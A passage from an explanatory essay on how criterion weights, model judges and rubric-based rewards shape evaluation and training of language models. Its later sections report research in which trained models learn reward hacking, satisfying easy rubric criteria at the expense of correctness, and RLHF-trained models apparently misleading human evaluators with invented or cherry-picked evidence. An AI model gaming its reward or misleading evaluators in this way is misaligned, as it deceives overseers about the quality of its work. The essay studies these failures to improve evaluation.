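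Instead of the effective weight, Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure they call the main effect. It is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a dimension fixed:

main effect = Var(average of C for each value of xᵢ) / Var(C).

When the relationship is a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the dimension and the composite. The main effect is never negative and can also capture curved relationships. Main effects can add up to more than 1 when the dimensions are correlated. The table shows the results for the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*.

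| Component | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review by academics | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Teacher-to-student ratio | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Citations per faculty member | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Review by recruiters | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| International students | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| International staff | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The recruiters' opinions had half the weight of the teacher-to-student ratio but a much larger main effect. Recruiters and academics probably admire many of the same universities, so knowing the recruiters' score helps to predict the academics' score, which has four times the weight. The size of the main effect therefore doesn't mean that recruiters' opinions caused half of the differences in rank. It measures how closely the ranking follows a dimension, while the nominal weight shows what would happen if only that dimension changed.

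Choosing different weights may not fix the mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues give a formula, which assumes straight-line relationships, for the weights that would produce a desired pattern of importance. The solution is unique, so if it includes a negative weight, no set of positive weights can produce that pattern. This was the case for most of the indexes they examined.

Exam boards have long known about the gap between intended and achieved weights. According to *The achieved weights of examination components*, the parts of an exam rarely contribute equally to the final rank order. *The Achieved Weightings of Assessment Objectives as a Source of Validity Evidence* (2014) compares the two for English school exams. Evaluators of generated text could publish the same comparison using only the scores they already have.

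### Regressing a verdict on the criteria

Some judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict of their own, so there is no formula to inspect. The regression that estimates human raters' weights works here too, with the judge's verdict in place of the raters' overall score.

The explained share, or R², is the proportion of the variance in the verdicts that the criterion scores can predict. It is 1 if the verdict is an exact weighted sum of the scores and 0 if the scores don't help predict it.

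*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Arena-Hard-Auto, the chatbot benchmark from the earlier experiments with sarcasm and factual errors. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall preference. The researchers fitted a weighted sum and a more flexible model that added squares and products of the scores. The table gives the share of variance the flexible model explained.

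| Judge | Explained share |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

The flexible model explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more than the weighted sum, so the judges were not simply using a more complicated formula of that kind. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their own rubrics.

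A low explained share can also have other causes. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge that sensibly gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in creative writing would look inconsistent in a regression over all the questions. Random errors in the criterion scores also lower the explained share. All four judges are now old models, and the exact figures matter less than the method.

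A high share doesn't prove that the judge is good either. If a judge formed one general impression and used it to score every criterion and the whole answer, the regression would explain the overall score completely. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this problem. In one set of comparisons, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, and a factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of qualities behind a set of scores, could barely separate them. They call this factor collapse. It may happen because better chatbots are better at most things, but even then we can't tell from the scores which quality the judge was responding to.

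Factor collapse also makes the estimated weights unreliable. When two criteria correlate at 0.93, the margin of error on each weight is about 2.7 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

An evaluator should run the regression on individual verdicts, not a finished leaderboard. When Feuer and colleagues used the benchmark's final rankings, the criteria explained at least 99.8 per cent of the variance. Those rankings combine hundreds of comparisons for each chatbot, which hides how poorly the criteria predict any single verdict.

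### Changing one quality at a time

Effective weights and regressions both take the criterion scores as given. If fluent prose has raised a report's accuracy score, both methods attribute the extra points to accuracy. The contamination in the earlier example would therefore make substance look more influential than it was.

The editing test described earlier avoids this problem and can also measure fluency's influence. Suppose an editor polishes Report B without changing its content, and its fluency score rises from 5 to 9. The manager's weight on fluency is 0.1, so the composite should rise by 0.4 points. If it rises by 1.04 instead, the other 0.64 points must have come from other dimensions. Each point of fluency then adds 0.26 to the composite, or 2.6 times its nominal weight. The opposite edit changes the supplier's price in Report B and nothing else. The accuracy score should fall, and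 if it does not, the nominal weight on accuracy will not help the manager catch that error.

An early version of this test used essays with no substance. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with students to build BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. Automated essay graders gave some of them high marks. Those graders relied largely on measurable features such as vocabulary and sentence structure. A current language model would probably notice that the essays were nonsense, so sensible prose with subtle errors is a harder test.

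In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with both kinds of edit. The judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Some edits changed only the presentation, while others made the claim broader or more certain. For instance, "may improve performance in this basin" could become a claim about all basins, or lose its "may". The researchers asked for graded scores and converted these to verdicts themselves, to compare judges at similar levels of stability.

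| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---:|
| Extend the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general property | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
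| Change how formal the language is | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the edits to presentation, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits to meaning. Both rates are needed, because a judge that gave every claim the same verdict would never be swayed by presentation. The judges' main weakness was missing changes in substance, and the results don't suggest that style dominated their judgements. Missed changes can still give fluency more influence over a ranking, because if true and false reports get similar accuracy scores, accuracy will have a small standard deviation and therefore a small effective weight.

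The low figure for hedges matters especially for fluent reports, because removing "may" makes a sentence smoother and more confident. But a judge could have lowered its score slightly without changing its verdict, and a composite score would reflect that smaller change.

Keeping the content fixed is difficult. Chen and colleagues had three people check the edits without knowing which version was the original. The language model that wrote the edits padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim about the evidence. In an early batch of 46 edits meant to preserve the meaning, most annotators thought that two thirds had changed how much the sentence claimed. A program that rejected certain phrases reduced that share to 11 per cent. The annotators still disagreed about added explanations, so the researchers left both types of lengthening edit out of the results.

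Length therefore needs its own test. *Judging the Judges* compared expanded answers with concise ones, and complete answers with truncated ones. Three of the five judges clearly preferred the expanded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise ones. All five chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88 per cent of the time. So a preference for longer text is partly reasonable, and an evaluator who tested only one kind of pair could easily misread it.

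### Changing the rubric

An evaluator can also keep the report fixed and change the instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict, from a criterion's wording alone, whether an answer would meet it. The classifier did better than chance on rubrics from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics.

That result may be less alarming than it sounds, because a criterion's wording should help to predict the verdict. A criterion that requires the exact dose of a drug is harder to meet than one that requires a polite tone. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests to see whether the verdict changed when the answer or the criterion did. In the first, a language model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept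 the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed for 16.8 per cent of answers from one model and 32.2 per cent from another.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so some of the reversals may have been faulty. The test is still worth repeating on any judge that decides a ranking, because a criterion that gets the same verdict whatever the report contains has an effective weight of zero.

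Even the numbers on the scale can make a difference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scales of seven judges so that, for example, 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. The descriptions of each level stayed the same. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, they also ran the original rubric twice and calculated

agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs.

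On a set of news summaries, reversing the scoring scale reduced Gemma-4-31B's agreement with itself by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only about 4. Gemma agreed with itself 97.7 per cent of the time on the normal scale and gave the same score under both scales 80.8 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2 and 81.9 per cent. The two models therefore look equally good if only agreement between the scales is compared. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the loss of agreement exceeded the researchers' 2-point threshold in 30 of 35 cases.

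Any test that edits a report needs the same subtraction. If Report B's composite changes by 0.3 points when the judge scores it again, a change of 0.4 after polishing is little evidence that the polishing affected the score. The evaluator should score each version several times and compare the averages.

Model judges can still be useful despite these failures. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models with different prompts and scales and found them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. The design rarely affected how accurately the judges classified answers as right or wrong, but it did affect how lenient they were. Changing the scale alone shifted the measured bias in ratings by up to 0.93 points. An evaluator comparing two systems should therefore use the same judge, prompt and scale for both.

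### Changing the weights and counting the moves

A further test is to keep the texts and scores fixed, shift the nominal weight between substance and expression in small steps, and note which reports change places when every composite is recalculated. Between Reports A and B, B wins until expression reaches one third of the weight, and then A wins. If the evaluator considers any expression weight from 20 to 40 per cent reasonable, B wins in only the lower two thirds of that range. Announcing B as the winner without mentioning this would hide how much the result depends on the choice of weights.

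*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries in six categories on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI and sorts them into tiers, tests how much the results depend on the category weights. Moving the two largest weights by 5 percentage points changed the tier of at most two countries, and weighting all categories equally changed the tier of one. A more extreme test, which gave two categories 30 per cent each and the other four 10 per cent each, changed the tier of ten countries, but the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.957 with the original.

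A high correlation between rankings can hide changes that matter. A developer who will use only the best report should check whether the top place changes, while someone choosing which reports need an editor should check whether any reports near the cutoff cross it. It also helps to rank the reports once without the fluency score. If the order stays the same, fluency did not directly decide it, although fluent prose may still have influenced the other scores.

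### Comparing with people who checked the facts

Human preferences cannot show whether a composite favours accurate reports, because fluent prose may have influenced those preferences too. Chen and colleagues also found that surface features, such as length, predicted the preferred answer for 55 to 67 per cent of pairs in five public datasets. In one of these, RewardBench, the designers had tried to prevent a bias towards length by making the preferred answers no longer than the rejected ones, so choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7 per cent of the time. A judge could agree fairly well with such labels without understanding the content.

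The pairs suggested earlier for testing RACE, in which the less accurate report is better written, would expose such a judge. Specialists should determine each report's accuracy by checking its claims against sources, ideally before anyone asks them which report they prefer.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), an article in the trade publication IT Brief, describes guidance on auditing model judges that Google published in October 2026. Google recommends repeating each evaluation to see whether the scores are stable, comparing the judge with human experts, and using several judges. It also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion to reduce the halo effect.

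For the comparison with experts, Google advises a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Suppose 90 of 100 reports are accurate and the judge approves all of them. It agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time but has not found a single bad report. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this type, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For a judge that approves everything, the agreement with the experts expected by chance is also 90 per cent, so its kappa is zero. A separate count of the inaccurate reports the judge caught is still useful, because missing them is the failure the manager cares about.

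*Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, an earlier guide on Google's website for Chrome developers, recommends refining the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently match people's, then testing it on new material. As with calibration, the judge may then pick up any tendency those people have to overrate fluent prose, and the new test would not reveal it.

Several judges can also share a mistake. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so five related models provide less independent evidence than five unrelated ones. A majority vote can also fail when most judges are lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback on faulty computer programs. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only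 from 17.6 to 14.8 per cent, but rejecting any feedback that at least four judges rejected reduced it to 2.8 per cent.

Experts disagree as well, and one expert's opinion may be a weak standard. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58 out of 1, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. If r is the reliability of one grader, the usual formula for the average of k graders is

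kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

By this formula, three such professors would reach about 0.81, which may be enough for many comparisons and costs far less than 17.

Adding graders reduces random disagreement but not a bias they all share. Nagl also cites studies in which human grades rose with an answer's length, its legal jargon and even the legibility of the handwriting. If every expert on a panel gives extra credit for polished prose, the average grade will consistently include that credit.

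## Using the composite to train or select models

Mistakes in a composite score matter more when a developer trains a model on it. If the score gives too much weight to polish, an evaluator who uses it will put a few reports in the wrong order, but a developer who trains on it will get a model that produces more polish, because training moves a model towards whatever raises its score most easily.

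The usual method is reinforcement learning. For each request, the model writes a group of drafts, often 16, and a judge gives each one a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make drafts like the above-average ones more likely. Only differences within the group matter. If all 16 drafts get 7 for accuracy, the accuracy score has no effect on training for that request, even if accuracy has most of the weight. A developer should therefore calculate effective weights from drafts of the same report, not from different reports.

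### Cheap points and expensive ones

Suppose an editor has an hour to raise Report B's composite under the manager's weights, which are 0.4 for accuracy and 0.1 for fluency. Checking every source would take the whole hour and raise accuracy from 9 to 10, which adds 0.4 to the composite. Polishing takes ten minutes per point, so 50 minutes would raise fluency from 5 to 10 and add 0.5. Polishing is the better choice for the score, although accuracy has four times the weight. The editor's return on each dimension is

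weight / cost of one point,

or 0.01 per minute for fluency and 0.0067 for accuracy. Accuracy would need more than six times fluency's weight before checking paid better.

In training, an improvement is hard to learn if the model rarely produces it by chance. Suppose half of the drafts have two extra points of fluency, worth 0.2, and one in 50 has an extra point of accuracy, worth 0.4. In a group of 16, about eight drafts are more fluent, and the chance that at least one is more accurate is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28 per cent. In the other 72 per cent of groups, the model can learn only to improve its fluency.

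Once every draft scores the maximum of 10 for fluency, more polish no longer raises the composite directly. But if the judge also gives fluent prose higher accuracy scores, the model can still gain from a more confident tone.

### Picking the best of many drafts

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, have it write many drafts and keep the one with the highest composite score. In the earlier example of effective weights, substance had 70 per cent of the weight and a standard deviation of 0.5, while expression had 30 per cent and a standard deviation of 2. If 20 drafts vary in this way, and the two scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the winner is on average 3.2 points better than a typical draft on expression but only 0.47 points better on substance. Choosing by substance alone would improve substance by an average of 0.93 points.

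If the better-written drafts tend to have weaker substance, choosing the draft with the highest composite score can give worse substance than choosing at random. With these figures, that happens when the correlation between writing quality and substance is below −0.58, and generating more drafts then lowers the chosen draft's expected substance further. If the composite was used only for selection, the developer can correct it and choose again from the same drafts, but training on it changes the drafts the model produces.

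### Higher approval without more correct answers

Developers met this problem before they used rubrics as rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those people's preferences. They then train the writing model to score well on the reward model. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that, past a certain point, this training lowers the writing model's score on a more trustworthy reward model.

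Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training would also mislead people. One small model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

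The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after training, but its correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. In their comments, the evaluators described invented or cherry-picked evidence and arguments that were consistent but untrue.

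A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the result. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed for the answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. They restored the full stories for both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer model, and prompted it to reason first. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

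The re-examination covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not decline as it had in the original setup, so the missing text cannot explain the whole difference. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team that real evaluators also lack time to check long sources. That fairly describes some human evaluation, but the original paper had presented its training setup as standard practice.

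The disagreement matters less for a developer designing a composite. A reward model that is given only the argument can reward plausibility but cannot check accuracy. The gain to 72 per cent suggests that the same kind of training can improve accuracy when both the writer and the judge have the source.

### A weighted sum or a single score

A rubric gives the reward a more explicit basis than a general preference does. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by reference answers. They compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted average of the marks. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls 0.9. In the implicit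 version, the judge sees the criteria and their importance but gives the whole answer one score from 1 to 10.

The implicit version did best overall. It beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, the medical test, and by 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. One reason may be that an answer that misses an essential criterion can more than make up the loss by meeting two important ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats it as a form of reward hacking when a model learns to meet easy criteria instead of a critical one. Reward hacking means raising an imperfect score at the expense of what the score is meant to measure.

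A single score from a judge still lets one criterion make up for another, but the developer can no longer read the rate from a formula. The regressions on model judges also showed that an overall verdict can follow the criteria only loosely. GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain there may come from training the model to score well with that particular judge. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is better evidence because those questions have known answers.

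Another comparison shows the effect of giving the judge more information. Models trained on a single score without a rubric reached 23.9 per cent on part of HealthBench. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7 per cent, and turning reference answers into rubrics raised it to 35.9 per cent, so about two thirds of the improvement came with the reference answer alone. Models trained with rubrics written by doctors scored 34.8 per cent, about the same as those trained with generated rubrics.

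### When coverage is the cheap gain

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on weighted rubric scores from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models checked the judge's verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly counted as satisfied and measured the weighted share that all three checkers rejected.

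| Training judge | Subject | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% | No upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the late gains were false. The judge would accept one part of a two-part requirement, credit a claim that the answer only implied, or accept something on the same general topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about one-seventh as often.

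The second problem lay in the rubric, and a better judge did not solve it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in that experiment, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of requests, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Criteria that required the answer to mention something had 90.2 per cent of the weight, so the model could raise its score by mentioning more.

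Here the easy gain came from coverage, which counts as substance, and the prose got worse. Moving weight from expression to substance in response could easily have made the problem worse. The weight needed to move within substance, from mentioning things to getting them right. The judges without the rubric were also language models, but their usual preference for longer answers would have pushed them towards the trained model.

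Developers can watch for the point where further training stops helping. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that the gains from training on rubrics rose and then declined on requests unlike those in the training set. It proposes scoring a random subset of the criteria at a time, so that the model cannot overfit to one fixed list.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no extra judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program calculates

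average of log p(answer | request) − log p(answer | request and rubric).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to its answer, and the program averages over words or parts of words. The result is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. It peaked within 100 training steps of the checkers' highest scores in all four runs, while the weak judge's rewards kept rising almost to the end. But this signal can only show how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so a developer could not use it to detect that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

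### Vetoes and caps

A pass condition prevents a model in training from offsetting a serious failure with high scores on other criteria. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by a mark of 0 or 1 for each criterion designed to catch reward hacking, so a single zero removes the whole reward. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, combine vetoes of this kind with limits on how much reward a model can gain by repeatedly improving the same quality.

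One simple limit is to count fluency only up to 8. Report A's 10 would then count as an 8, while Report B could still gain three points by becoming more fluent. Once every draft in a group reached 8, they would all get the same credit for fluency, and training could raise the composite only by improving the other scores. The cap would not change fluency's effect on those scores.

Vetoes cause a problem in training that they don't cause in ranking. If only one draft in 20 passes, a group of 16 drafts has a 44 per cent chance of containing none that pass. All the rewards are then zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. A developer could give partial credit for accuracy at first and introduce the veto once the model passes more often.

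A veto also depends on a reliable check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can verify and, for each remaining criterion, shows the model judge only the evidence it needs. For the manager's report, a program could compare the price with the supplier's published price without evaluating the prose.

Keeping the rubric secret offers less protection. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a prompt for generating poems that would score well with a judge using a hidden rubric. The agents saw only the scores. One agent, Claude Fable 5, tried different styles, looked for features shared by the high-scoring poems and tested them one by one. With up to 1,000 scores, it closed 91 per cent of the gap in score between a prompt written without guidance and one written with the rubric in view.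 The rubrics rewarded features of style, which may be easier to discover this way than a standard of factual accuracy.

### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

In September 2026, researchers at Meta announced "Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI", a method for training models to write more like experts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Without a length limit, models had written two or three times as much as the original authors, which tended to raise their scores.

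GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each served as writer and judge. The judges preferred the model's text to the expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on the pairing, when asked which version was better. Li's team then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each section. The model's text scored higher every time with those rubrics.

The rubrics were mostly long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model could satisfy them by cramming a summary of the whole paper into one section, while the human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

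To correct this, the researchers had another model revise the rubric-writing instructions. In each round they gave it the current instructions, the gap between the expert and model scores, and the examples where the expert's text scored lower. It had to widen the gap in the expert's favour by rewarding quality rather than superficial signs of authorship. A length limit on the instructions stopped it from simply adding criteria.

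The first trial used 52 sections, from eight papers for revising the instructions and five for checking them. On the five checking papers, the expert text's average score overtook the model text's in the fourth of seven rounds. The expert average rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so three quarters of the change in the gap came from lower scores for the model's text. The revised rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection, and content that belonged in the section.

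Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on rubrics of this kind. They used separate rubrics for continuing published stories and for writing Wikipedia sections from only the article's title and the section heading. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the expert text scores 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
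| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

For paper sections, the researchers made three successive rubrics and reported each model's lowest score. This precaution was necessary because, after the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubric it had trained on, above the experts, but its score on the second fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Further training on both rubrics reversed that drop. On the third rubric, the only one not used in training, the final model scored 9.6, up from 8.4 and level with Claude Opus 5.5.

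The weak Wikipedia result has at least two possible causes. Li's team points partly to the Qwen judge that gave the rewards during training. The task also supplied no source, whereas the paper-section task included the rest of the paper. Rubrics can teach a model to select and arrange facts it already has, but a model that doesn't know an obscure subject needs the facts first. Larger models scored high on the same task, which fits that explanation.

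In blind comparisons, people preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained version's 16 times out of 18 for paper sections and 19 times out of 20 for stories. All the raters were study authors, and the paper sections came from their own papers, so they knew the subject well. The comparisons show that training improved this model, but not that its writing matched the experts' or beat that of the leading models. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) contrasts the 38 judgements with a claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, to have "solved the AI slop problem".

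### Human authorship as a stand-in for substance

Expert text has an advantage as a standard because its authors usually know the subject and have decided what the reader needs. The revised rubrics also seem to measure more than whether a human wrote the text, since well-written human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37.

But an expert's section and a model's section differ in many ways, and the revision procedure can use any of those differences to rank the expert's section higher. Suppose a human expert wrote Report A and a model wrote Report B. The procedure would keep changing the rubric until A won, and giving expression more than a third of the weight would be enough. Report A, which has the wrong price, would then become the example of good writing. This is less likely with published papers than with hurried business reports, but as models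 get better at checking facts, the human text will more often be the less accurate one.

The second paper rubric shows a related weakness. It exposed faults in the model after one round of training, but with GPT-5.6 as judge, it scored seven of the nine other models above the experts. The revision apparently captured one writer's habits rather than a general standard of quality.

Rubrics can also miss obvious differences in style. Training raised the story model's average sentence length from 13 to 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals. Adding a reward for matching the originals' sentence length, punctuation and similar features brought the average down to 20 words, but the rubric score was 8.2 with or without that reward.

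The method stops when the revised rubrics can no longer separate human text from the model's. Text that a judge cannot tell from an expert's may still contain errors that the judge cannot see, so reaching that point would not guarantee accuracy, just as perfect naturalness does not guarantee it in translation.

Developers could use the same revision procedure to target accuracy more directly if each pair contained an expert's section and a copy with one important result changed, as in the editing tests described earlier. The two texts would otherwise be identical, so a rubric could score the original higher only by penalising the error.
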